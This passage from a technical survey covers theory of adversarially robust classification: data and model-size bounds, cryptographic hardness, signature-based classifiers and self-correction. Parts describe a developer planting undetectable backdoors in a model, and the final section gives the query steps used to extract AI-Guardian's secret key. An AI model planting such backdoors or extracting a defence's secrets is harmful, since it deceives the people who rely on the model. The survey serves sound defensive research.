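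Each coordinate of *w* is mostly noise. The noise largely cancels when the learner adds up 10,000 products, but an attacker can make it all count in one direction. Moving every coordinate of *x* by 0.5 against the sign of the matching coordinate of *w* lowers the sum by about 16,400, and nearly every input gets the wrong label. If the learner instead sets *w* to the average of ten examples, *w* contains much less noise, and the same attack lowers the sum by only 6,400. The remaining 3,600 is more than five times the new standard deviation of 645, so the classifier is robust to this attack.

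Schmidt and his co-authors proved that this extra cost is unavoidable. For an attacker who may change each coordinate by ε, up to a small constant, the number of examples *n* that robust learning requires satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c',$$

where *c* and *c′* are constants. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much computing time it uses. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the factor √*d* is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

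The proof of the lower bound uses an attacker who knows only the training set. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from it, subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. To anyone who has seen only the training set, the two classes then have identical distributions, so no learning algorithm can produce a classifier that beats chance. When the training set is small, the estimate is close to zero in every coordinate, so the attacker can make these changes without exceeding ε.

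The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a template for its class slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for ordinary learning. A linear classifier needs many more to become robust, but a learner that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 still needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robustness. The step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

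The experiments also suggested a shortage of data. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly classified almost all of the training set under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. More data would probably help in such cases, but a better learning algorithm might achieve the same with the existing images.

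Some of the extra examples needed for robust learning can be unlabelled. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) cites a 2019 result that, given enough unlabelled data, robust learning takes no more labelled examples than ordinary learning.

### Why the extra data may be modest

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn replied that the amount of data cannot be a severe obstacle if a robust classifier exists and computing time is free. Suppose the learner has a list of *N* candidate classifiers, one of which has no robust risk. It tests them all and keeps one that withstands every allowed attack on every training example. A classifier with a robust risk above δ passes *n* such tests with probability at most

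$$(1-\delta)^n\le e^{-\delta n}.$$

With *n* = ln(3*N*)/δ examples, the probability that any bad candidate passes is at most one in three, so the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The Gaussian task amounts to choosing among about 2^*d* possible centres, so for *d* = 3,072 and δ = 1%, about 213,000 examples would be enough.

No computer could test 2³⁰⁷² classifiers, so in this argument the obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn extended the argument to data that a neural network could generate. The number of examples needed then grows roughly with the number of weights in the generator times its number of layers. For a generator with 100 million weights and 50 layers, that product is 5 billion. This is an upper bound, and the true requirement may be much lower, but "modest" here means polynomial, and a polynomial number of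 examples can still be too large to be practical.

### Classes of finite VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues asked which classes of classifiers can be learned robustly whatever the distribution of the data. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3, because lines can split the three corners of a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any four points.

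The same number of examples can be enough to get close to the best classifier in the class for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. When it is finite, the learner can choose the member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

When an attacker can perturb inputs, a learner that must choose a classifier from the class can fail even if the class has VC dimension 1. In one example, the perturbation sets of the points do not overlap, and the correct label is always +1. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at a few "trap" points of its own, which it labels −1. No two classifiers share a trap, so the class cannot label two points in all four ways, and its VC dimension is at most 1. But each trap lies inside the perturbation set of some point, so an attacker can move that point to the trap.

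Suppose a class contains one classifier for each possible third of the points, and each classifier has traps near the points in its third. Suppose also that the data come only from points where one particular classifier has no traps. A learner that has seen only some of these points cannot tell which classifiers are safe at the others. If it must pick a classifier from the class, it will often pick one with traps near points it has not seen.

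A vote among classifiers avoids the problem. At any trap, only one classifier in the class is wrong, so the majority of any three is right everywhere. The voting rule is not in the class, and learners that may output a rule outside the class are called improper.

Montasser and his co-authors proved that improper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their method trains classifiers on many small subsets of the data and combines them by a vote. If the class has VC dimension *v* and contains a classifier with no robust risk, the number of examples needed to bring the robust risk down to ε is at most of order

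$$\frac{v\,v^*}{\varepsilon},$$

apart from logarithms and a term for the chance of failure. Here *v*\* is the dual VC dimension, which measures how many classifiers a suitable choice of inputs can split in every possible way. For linear classifiers, *v*\* is at most proportional to *v*, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the VC dimension. In general, *v*\* can be almost as large as $2^{v+1}$, which is over 10³⁰ for *v* = 100.

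The theorem shows that robust learning from such a class needs only a finite amount of data, but two difficulties remain. The method must repeatedly find a classifier that withstands every attack on a subset of the data, which may be infeasible. The guarantee is also relative to the best classifier in the class, which may be poor. For example, if an attacker can turn any input into any other, no classifier can do better than one that gives every input the same label, which is easy to learn.

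### How large the network must be

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied how many adjustable parameters a model needs. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant *L* of the function the model computes. Moving an input by an ℓ2 distance *r* changes the output by at most *Lr*, so when *L* is small, small changes to an input cannot alter the output much.

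Suppose that the labels contain some noise of variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. If a model with *p* parameters fits *n* training examples with a mean squared error of σ² − ε or less, it has partly memorised the noise. Under the conditions of the theorem, with high probability, every such model satisfies

$$L\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

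where the symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithms. About *n* parameters are enough merely to fit *n* examples, but a smooth fit needs about *n* times *d*. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so *nd* is about 47 million. If we leave out the constants and the factor ε/σ, the minimum Lipschitz constant varies with model size as follows:

| Parameters | √(*nd*/*p*) for MNIST |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
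| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 3 million | 4.0 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that the output of any smooth function on random inputs stays close to its average. The probability that a particular smooth function fits all *n* noisy labels, which vary between −1 and +1, is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For at least one of them to fit the data, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*².

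A simple construction shows that about *nd* parameters can be enough to fit the training data smoothly. It stores each training input with its label and places a small smooth bump at that input. For MNIST this takes 60,000 × 785, or about 47.1 million parameters. The resulting function returns 0 far from every stored image, so it has learned nothing about new digits. The law therefore concerns the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit, and a model can have that many without being a good classifier.

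Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. They argued that the relevant dimension is the number of ways in which digits vary, not the number of pixels. For an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts about 1 to 10 million parameters. They called this discussion highly speculative, partly because the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and measured accuracy on new images, while the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

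Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. This prediction depends heavily on ImageNet's effective dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which, multiplied by the dataset's 14 million images, gives only 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may understate the dimension that matters for the law, but the difference shows that the theorem alone gives little guidance on how large a robust classifier of photographs must be.

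The law is also weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that about *n* parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. The bound for arbitrary data is of order $n^{1/d}$, which is only 1.01 for MNIST if *d* is 784.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, linked the law to performance on new data, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Suppose the noise has variance 0.04 and a model reaches a training error of 0.01. If an attack can change the model's output by at most 0.05, its training error under attack is at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. Its expected error on new data is at least 0.04 even without an attack, because no model can predict the noise. A smooth model that memorises noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is. More and colleagues also extended the smoothness bound to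 robust losses, where it remains of order $n^{1/d}$ for arbitrary data. For functions with a small loss, they derived a bound that also depends on the size of the attack.

### Learning from averages

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that it does for some task, using a restricted model of learning in which the algorithm can only make statistical queries and never sees individual examples. In each query it specifies a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of at most τ. A learner with real data could answer such a query by averaging over about 1/τ² examples, or 10,000 for τ = 0.01. Many standard methods fit this model, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

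Their task relies on distributions that look alike to anyone who computes simple averages. For example, let *A* take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and let *B* take the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal distribution. But they have no values in common, so someone who looks at individual values can tell the distributions apart, even after small changes to those values. If *A* and *B* take more values, they can match as many moments of the normal distribution as desired.

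The task places such a pair along a few secret directions in a high-dimensional space. Along these directions, one class follows *A* and the other follows *B*, with a slight blur. Along every other direction, both classes are standard normal. A classifier that uses the secret directions can separate the classes robustly, and by the earlier counting argument, a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough to identify one. But there are exponentially many possible sets of secret directions, and each query can detect only a tiny fraction of them. A learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if every answer has exponentially small error.

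This version is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn added a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use that coordinate to separate the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference, which leaves the learner with the original problem.

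The theorem does not cover algorithms that examine individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn expected those to fail too but could not prove it. They pointed out that every known problem that is exponentially hard for statistical queries but has a fast solution involves linear equations over finite fields.

### A task built from a pseudorandom generator

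Under a hardness assumption from cryptography, the result extends to all polynomial-time algorithms. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no feasible computation can distinguish from a truly random string. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used this to construct a classification task in which one class is the generator's outputs and the other is random strings.

Suppose that the generator turns a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit output, so that at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are outputs. Consider a classifier that labels a string "generated" if it lies within 10 bit flips of an output. An attacker who flips up to 10 bits can never make it misclassify an output, and can make it misclassify a random string only if that string is within 20 flips of an output. Fewer than one random string in 100 million is that close. A robust classifier therefore exists,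 but running it may mean searching through 2¹²⁸ seeds. No feasible classifier does noticeably better than chance, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The task therefore belongs to the world in which a robust classifier exists but nobody can run it.

They needed a task with a classifier that is fast to run but hard to learn, so they used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs recognisable. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues describe, the generator repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by *N*, the product of two secret primes. It outputs the last result in full and, for each earlier result, 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd.

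With *N* = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 2, the results are 4, 16, 25 and 9, so the output is 0, 0, 1 and then 9. Someone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can work backwards. The number 9 has four square roots modulo 77, which are 3, 25, 52 and 74. Only 25 is a square modulo 77, so the previous result must have been 25, which is odd and so matches the output bit 1. The same method recovers 16 and then 4. A long random string would almost never pass this test. For large primes, nobody knows a feasible way to carry out the test without the factors.

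As in the previous task, an extra bit makes ordinary learning easy. Every pseudorandom string starts with 0 and every random string with 1, so a classifier that reads the first bit is always right. An attacker can make this classifier always wrong by flipping that bit, but a learner that expected the flip could reverse its answer. To defeat every learner, the attacker instead sets the first bit to 0 for both classes. The learner must then distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones without the trapdoor, and no feasible algorithm can do much better than chance.

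Bubeck, Lee and colleagues claimed that the trapdoor also gives a fast classifier that withstands very large changes. Degwekar and colleagues disputed this, because working backwards requires the last number to be intact. The classifier can try undoing every possible set of flips, but a string of 1,000 bits has about 500,000 possible sets of two flips and 8 trillion sets of five, so this is feasible only for a fixed, small number of flips. It is an open question in number theory whether knowing the factors helps against more flips.

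### Repairing the construction

Degwekar and colleagues used an error-correcting code to fix the problem. Such a code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some of its bits change. They also used a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which assigns a bit to each string *x* and is infeasible to predict without the secret key *k*. Every input in one class is 0 followed by an encoding of *x* together with $F_k(x)$, and every input in the other is 1 followed by an encoding of *x* together with the opposite of $F_k(x)$.

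A classifier that knows the key *k* ignores the first bit, decodes the rest and checks whether the final bit equals $F_k(x)$. This classifier is fast and works even if an attacker flips an eighth of the bits. A learner without the key can use only the first bit, which the attacker erases. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist. If the designers replace $F_k$ with a function that no feasible program can compute on typical inputs, nobody can run a robust classifier, with or without a key.

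These tasks are contrived, because without an attacker the learner succeeds only by using a bit that gives away the answer. Degwekar and colleagues built a less artificial example from a linear code, a set of bit strings in which adding any two members bit by bit, modulo 2, gives another member. One class consists of random members of the code, and the other of random members with every bit flipped. A learner can work out the whole code from examples by solving linear equations, then classify inputs perfectly and generate new ones.

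The attacker flips a few bits at random, about 10 in a string of 10,000. Separating the classes then requires solving learning parity with noise, a problem for which nobody knows a feasible algorithm. But the designer of the code can keep a secret matrix that makes the classes easy to separate despite the flips. In this task, a learner can know the data thoroughly and still be unable to classify them robustly.

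Similar theorems exist for ordinary learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits made of a few layers of majority gates. These circuits are simple relatives of neural networks, yet neural networks can be trained to work well on photographs. So a proof that an artificial task is infeasible is weak evidence about natural tasks. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn considered hardness for natural data the most important question they left open, and noted that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

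### The win-win theorem

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a task has a classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs in each class under every allowed attack, but a single efficient attacker can hold every feasibly learned classifier to at most 60%. Then one-way functions exist. They called this a win-win result because either learners can feasibly find a robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new source of one-way functions.

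The proof considers the inputs after the attacker has changed them. The robust classifier can still tell the two classes apart, so their distributions must be very different. But no feasible algorithm can tell them apart, because a learner could have used that algorithm as a classifier. A standard theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function. The idea is to use a program that takes a class and some random bits, generates an input from that class and applies the attack. The program is easy to run, but anyone who could reliably recover the class and random bits from its output could tell the classes apart, which is infeasible.

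The exact percentages matter little. Degwekar and colleagues' condition also holds if a robust classifier is right 95% of the time and no learned classifier exceeds 90%. If a learner can generate new examples of each class, the task also comes close to public-key encryption. The sender encrypts a bit by generating an example of the corresponding class and applying the attack, and the receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier.

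Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if a natural task, such as classifying images, produced cryptography. They therefore suggested that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably a feasible algorithm for finding it that researchers have not yet discovered. This is a judgement about plausibility and does not follow from the theorem. Finding a one-way function in image data would be strange, because cryptographers work hard to remove every pattern that a learner could exploit, and photographs are full of such patterns. But it would not contradict what most cryptographers believe, since they already think that one-way functions exist.

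The construction also needs a program that generates the data. For photographs, an image generator only approximates the real distribution. The theorem would apply to the generator's images, which might be easier or harder to learn from than real ones.

Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. Their definition of hardness requires a single attacker who defeats every feasibly learned classifier without adapting to any of them. This strengthens their result on artificial tasks, since even such an attacker succeeds there, but it weakens the win-win theorem, because attackers of image classifiers usually compute their changes from the particular network they want to fool.

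Robust learning for photographs could therefore be infeasible in a way the theorem does not cover. Every network we can feasibly train might have errors that an attacker who studies it can find, even if no single attack works against all of them. Degwekar and colleagues could prove only that, for each time limit, some attacker defeats all classifiers that run within that limit, and this attacker may need more time than the classifiers. They did not know whether this weaker kind of hardness would also produce one-way functions.

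*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds on the computing time needed for ordinary learning without cryptographic assumptions. It uses NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst case, and also takes into account how many examples the learner uses. If a similar result held for robust learning, training a robust classifier could be infeasible even if cryptography were impossible.

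## Tasks in which cryptographic tools protect the classifier

Degwekar and colleagues used cryptography to build tasks on which the learner fails. Cryptography might also protect the classifier if it could make adversarial examples as hard to find as decryption keys. The classifier would then have a high robust risk $R_U$ but a low risk $R_A$ against every polynomial-time attacker.

### An attack that runs in polynomial time

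For one family of tasks, limiting the attacker's computing time hardly helps the classifier. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) considered inputs whose *n* coordinates are independent and measured distance by the number of coordinates the attacker changes (the Hamming distance). If a classifier errs on a constant share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make it err on nearly every input by changing on the order of √*n* coordinates, which is on the order of 100 when *n* is 10,000.

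Suppose each input is a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, and a classifier errs on the 1% of records with the most heads, meaning more than about 5,116. By turning tails into heads, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of records with at most about 233 changes. The errors are easy to find in this case because each added head brings a record closer to them. The concentration theorems imply that errors are about this close wherever they lie, but the theorems don't provide a method for finding them.

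Mahloujifar and Mahmoody built an attack on classifiers by adapting one on coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties try to agree on a random bit. The attacker goes through the input's *n* coordinates in order. At each one, the attacker keeps the coordinates settled so far, fills in the rest at random many times and counts how often the classifier errs. If another value for the current coordinate would raise that frequency noticeably, the attacker uses it. Roughly speaking, each change raises the chance of an error by 1/√*n*, so on the order of √*n* changes bring it close to 1.

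The attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, but does need the true label of every simulated input. For photographs, a person might have to label each one.

Filling in the remaining coordinates at random works because they are independent. The theorem therefore does not cover photographs, whose pixels depend on one another. It also does not cover ℓ∞ attacks, in which the attacker may change every coordinate but only slightly. The classifier must also make some errors before the attack, although their share may shrink as *n* grows. If the share shrinks more slowly than (log *n*)/√*n*, the attacker still needs to change only a vanishing fraction of the coordinates.

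### A signature on every input

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody then worked with Garg and Jha to build a task that the theorem does not cover. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines robustness through a game, as cryptographers do for encryption. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh input *x* with label *y*, and gives *x* and *y* to the attacker, who may also query the classifier and draw more examples. The attacker wins by returning an input within the allowed distance of *x* to which the classifier gives a label other than *y*.

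The classifier may also refuse to answer. The attacker loses if the classifier refuses an altered input, but refusing an unaltered input counts as an error, so a classifier that refuses everything fails.

The construction uses digital signatures. A signer signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Someone with only the public key cannot feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

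The construction starts with any classifier *h* that does well on ordinary inputs but has adversarial examples. In a first version, every input *x* arrives with a short signature of *x*. A new classifier checks the signature, returns *h*(*x*) if it is valid and refuses otherwise. An attacker who changes *x* needs a new signature and cannot feasibly compute one. Changing only the signature does not help, because *x* keeps its label.

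This version has two defects. First, the learner needs the public key, which the training examples do not contain. If learners could receive extra information, someone could give them a robust classifier. Second, only the holder of the private key can produce examples. Garg and colleagues removed both defects by drawing a fresh pair of keys for every input and attaching the public key to the input.

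That change lets the attacker replace the attached key with one of their own and sign an altered *x* with the matching private key. Garg and colleagues therefore stored the public key in an error-correcting code. The attacker has to change a large share of the encoded bits before they decode to a different key. If σ is the signature and [*vk*] the encoded public key, the finished classifier is

$$h_n(x,\sigma,[vk])=\begin{cases}h(x)&\text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }x\text{ under }vk,\\ \text{refuse}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

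For example, let *x* be a 784-pixel black-and-white image of a digit, and suppose flipping 20 pixels is enough to fool *h*. Let the signature have 500 bits and the encoded key 100,000 bits, with a code that can correct errors in 10% of them. An attacker with unlimited time finds the 20 pixels, tries every possible signature until one passes, and wins by changing at most 520 bits. A polynomial-time attacker who may change 10,000 bits wins only on the inputs that *h* gets wrong anyway, apart from a negligible chance of forging a signature.

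In the theorem, the signature's length grows only as a power of log *n*. Signatures that short require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, a stronger assumption than cryptographers usually make.

Some other classifier for the same task might resist even attackers with unlimited computing power. To address this, Garg and colleagues applied their construction to tasks, like those of Degwekar and colleagues, for which no polynomial-time learner can find a robust classifier. An unlimited attacker can then defeat, on nearly all inputs, every classifier that such a learner produces. There is still a classifier for the task that withstands every polynomial-time attacker.

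The classifier is protected only because it refuses to classify altered images. The attacker in the example could use 10,000 changes to replace the whole digit, and the classifier would still make no error because it would refuse the result. But it would also refuse a digit with one harmless speck of dust, and an attacker who only wants to stop it from working can do so by flipping one pixel.

### A classifier that must always answer

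A classifier that reads road signs for a car cannot refuse to answer, so Garg and colleagues built a second task in which the classifier must always answer. Each input contains an encoded string *x*, an encoded public key and many copies of a string that may be a signature of *x*. The copied string is a valid signature if the label is 1, and a random string that fails the signature check if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

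Suppose there are 10,000 copies of 500 bits each, and the attacker may change 1,000 bits, too few to alter what the encoded *x* and the encoded key decode to. The attacker would have to spoil every copy to change the classifier's output from 1 to 0, but 1,000 changes leave at least 9,000 copies intact. Changing the output from 0 to 1 requires only one valid signature, which an attacker with unlimited computing power can find by search and write over one copy with at most 500 changes. This attacker therefore succeeds on every input labelled 0, which is half of all inputs, while a polynomial-time attacker almost never succeeds.

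This classifier has a robust risk of one half, so by the usual measure it is no better than a coin toss, although it is safe from any attacker who cannot forge signatures. But the label in this task is only whether a signature is valid. Unlike the version with refusals, this construction cannot be applied to an existing problem such as recognising digits.

### From a robustness gap to hard problems

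Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If a classifier is noticeably safer against polynomial-time attackers than against unlimited ones, then some problems in NP are hard on average, not only in the worst case.

The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into the problem of solving a logical formula. A program trains the classifier, draws a fresh input *x* with label *y*, and writes a formula that has a solution exactly when some input within the allowed distance of *x* gets a label other than *y*. Any solution describes such an input. If adversarial examples exist for 60% of inputs but feasible attackers can find them for only 5%, then 60% of the formulas have solutions, but no feasible algorithm solves more than 5% of all the formulas.

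The program combines many formulas into each puzzle and requires solutions to at least 32.5% of them, halfway between the two rates. With thousands of formulas, a puzzle almost certainly has a solution. A feasible algorithm might do better on a batch than on single formulas, so Garg and colleagues used a further argument, which repeats the whole procedure, to show that the algorithm's chance of success is negligible.

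The theorem applies to any task in which a program can efficiently generate the data and check distances. So if P = NP, a polynomial-time attacker on such a task could find adversarial examples about as often as they exist. However, the theorem does not yield one-way functions. A one-way function requires a way to generate a puzzle together with its solution, whereas the program here generates formulas without generating their solutions. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap in robustness would yield one-way functions.

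### Who signs the inputs

The obvious objection to the signature construction is that its security comes from whoever produces the data. Photographs of road signs do not come with signatures that depend on every pixel. If they did, the defender would be solving an authentication problem, and the classifier itself could be as fragile as before.

The fresh keys are a partial answer, because no authority has to hold a long-term secret and anyone can generate examples of the task. But an attacker who may submit any input can also draw a new pair of keys, sign an image that fools *h* and attach the matching public key, and the classifier will accept it. The construction works only against an attacker who must start from a given input and change a limited number of its bits. Gilmer and colleagues considered this restriction unrealistic in many settings. A camera that signed its images with a permanent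 private key would prevent this forgery, but it would also sign its picture of a road sign that someone had covered with stickers.

Garg and colleagues answered the broader charge that their task is ad hoc by writing that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all. They also argued that the effect might extend to natural tasks, because a high-dimensional input can be altered in exponentially many ways, and cryptography shows that computationally bounded searches of spaces that large can be far less powerful than unbounded ones.

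Their first point is sound, since a single example refutes the claim that hardness can never help. The second is weaker, because a large search space protects the defender only if nothing guides the search. An attacker on a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to raise or lower every input by ε, but can find the best one from the signs of the 1,000 weights. A neural network's gradient usually guides the search too. Garg and colleagues did not show that any trained image classifier has a gap between $R_A$ and $R_U$. They suggested looking for one by developing certificates that cover only polynomial-time attackers, because existing certificates assume an unlimited attacker and may understate how safe a model is.

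### Self-correction

Cryptography can also hide a model's errors from its owner. In 2022 Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that a company training a model for a client can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no feasible test detects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that screens tax returns. Any fraudulent return can be changed slightly, perhaps by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", so that the model accepts it. Finding these adversarial examples is feasible only with the company's secret key.

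Goldwasser and colleagues proposed removing these errors without looking for them. They used self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. The defender runs the model on random inputs and computes the wanted answer from the outputs, never relying on the model's output for the original input.

The simplest case is a linear function over a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a prime. Let *f* be a model of a function of the form *a*·*x*, and suppose it is wrong on 1% of inputs, which an attacker has chosen. To evaluate it at *x*, the defender draws a random *r* and computes

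$$f(x+r)-f(r).$$

If both replies are right, the result is *a*·*x* + *a*·*r* − *a*·*r* = *a*·*x*. For example, let the true function be 3*x* modulo 7 and take *x* = 5, so the right answer is 15 modulo 7, which is 1. With *r* = 4, the defender asks for the function's values at 5 + 4 = 2 (modulo 7) and at 4. The correct replies are 6 and 5, and their difference is 1.

Because *r* is uniformly random, *x* + *r* is too, whatever *x* the attacker picked. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of returning a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. If the defender repeats the procedure 15 times with fresh random values and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below 2 in 10 billion.

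This guarantee covers every *x*, so it has no perturbation set. It also holds however much computing power the attacker has. The attacker may know the model, all its errors and the whole procedure, but not the random values, which the defender draws after receiving *x*.

The result does not contradict Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem, even though uniformly random lists of remainders have independent coordinates. Their attacker could easily find errors in the original model. But the theorem applies only to a model with a substantial chance of error before the attack, and the corrected model has almost no chance of error on any input.

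Real numbers are harder, because *x* + *r* may fall outside the range of valid inputs, or in a part of that range where the attacker has placed the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues assumed that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region in *n* dimensions. In their method, the defender draws two points on a line through *x*, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender then fits a straight line to the model's outputs at those points and extends it to *x*. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results.

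Extending the line magnifies small errors. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, half of all points lie more than 0.993 from the centre. If *x* is the centre, the two points are typically about 0.01 apart and about 1 away from *x*, so an error in either reply grows about a hundredfold. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the model is within δ/(20*n*) of the true labels on most inputs, the answer at every *x* is within δ of a fixed linear function, except with negligible probability. For δ = 1 and *n* = 100, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. The number of queries does not depend on *n*, and the method needs no training data.

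If the true labels contain only harmless random noise, a refined version that also uses some labelled examples reduces the growth in error from order *n* to order *n*^0.9. It also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

For a polynomial of degree *d*, the defender queries *d* + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial through the replies. The error grows by a factor of order (*nd*²)^*d*. Ignoring constants, this factor is 160,000 when *n* = 100 and *d* = 2. In a closely related setting, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some growth of the form *n* raised to a multiple of *d* is unavoidable. For certain functions of bits, including shallow decision trees, they can instead rebuild an entire clean model.

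All these results assume that the true labels nearly follow a simple formula, which lets the defender compute the answer at *x* from answers at random points. No comparable formula is known for photographs, since the labels of two random photographs do not determine the label of a third. Randomised smoothing needs no formula because it queries noisy copies of *x*, but a malicious developer can make the model wrong everywhere near *x* without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

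### Classifiers with a secret key

Other researchers have put a secret directly into an image classifier. None of the schemes below has a proof that breaking it is as hard as breaking a cipher, and attackers who knew everything about one of them except the key have defeated it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) proposes two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to learn anything about it. A fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second test, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The defender may use randomness generated anew for each input.

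Passing these tests is not enough for security. An attacker who knows how the defender draws the random values can simulate many draws and search for an input that fools the classifier on most of them. Self-correction resists this attack because no input fools the classifier on most draws.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes an early keyed classifier, which rearranges the pixels of every image in a secret order before passing it to a network trained on images in that order. The attacker knew the design and training data and could observe the classifier's output, but did not know the order. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the error rate under four attacks was 92% to 100% for an ordinary network and 9% to 18% for the keyed one. On unaltered digits, the keyed network's error rate was 1.4% to 3%,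 compared with 1% for the ordinary network.

An attacker cannot try all of the roughly 10¹⁹³⁰ ways to arrange 784 pixels, but may not need to know the order. The permutation and the network together form a function of the original pixels. An attacker can query that function to estimate which changes raise its error, or train a substitute on its outputs, as Goodfellow and Papernot described. Taran and colleagues left gradient-free attacks to future work. They also conceded that anyone who sees the rearranged image can easily find the key. Replacing a leaked key requires training a new network.

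*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) instead shuffles the pixels within small blocks, using the same key for every block. A block of 16 pixels has 16! possible orders, or about 21 trillion, which is fewer than the number of 45-bit keys. The adaptive attack in its experiments guessed keys at random, so it tested little more than the weakest way to break a cipher. A partly correct key is also likely to help an attacker more here than against a good cipher, where one wrong bit produces gibberish. An order that is right for most pixels should give the attacker mostly useful gradients.

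AI-Guardian, which appeared at a leading security conference in 2023, shows how little the number of keys may matter. Its secret has three parts: a mask that selects pixels to discard, a pattern that replaces them, and a rearrangement of the class labels. The designers reported 98% robustness and argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to obtain the secret. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered it by asking questions:

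- **The mask.** Carlini submitted a black image and then 784 images that each had one bright pixel. If a bright pixel did not change the output, the mask discarded it. There are about 10²³⁶ possible masks, and 785 queries identified the right one.
- **The labels.** The defence relied on a public network trained to give the rearranged labels when the pattern was present. Changes that moved an image from its own class to its secret partner were therefore unusually easy to find, and this revealed the pairs without any queries to the defended system.
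- **The pattern.** With the other parts known, Carlini searched for the pattern that best reproduced the defended system's outputs, reusing the answers to earlier queries.

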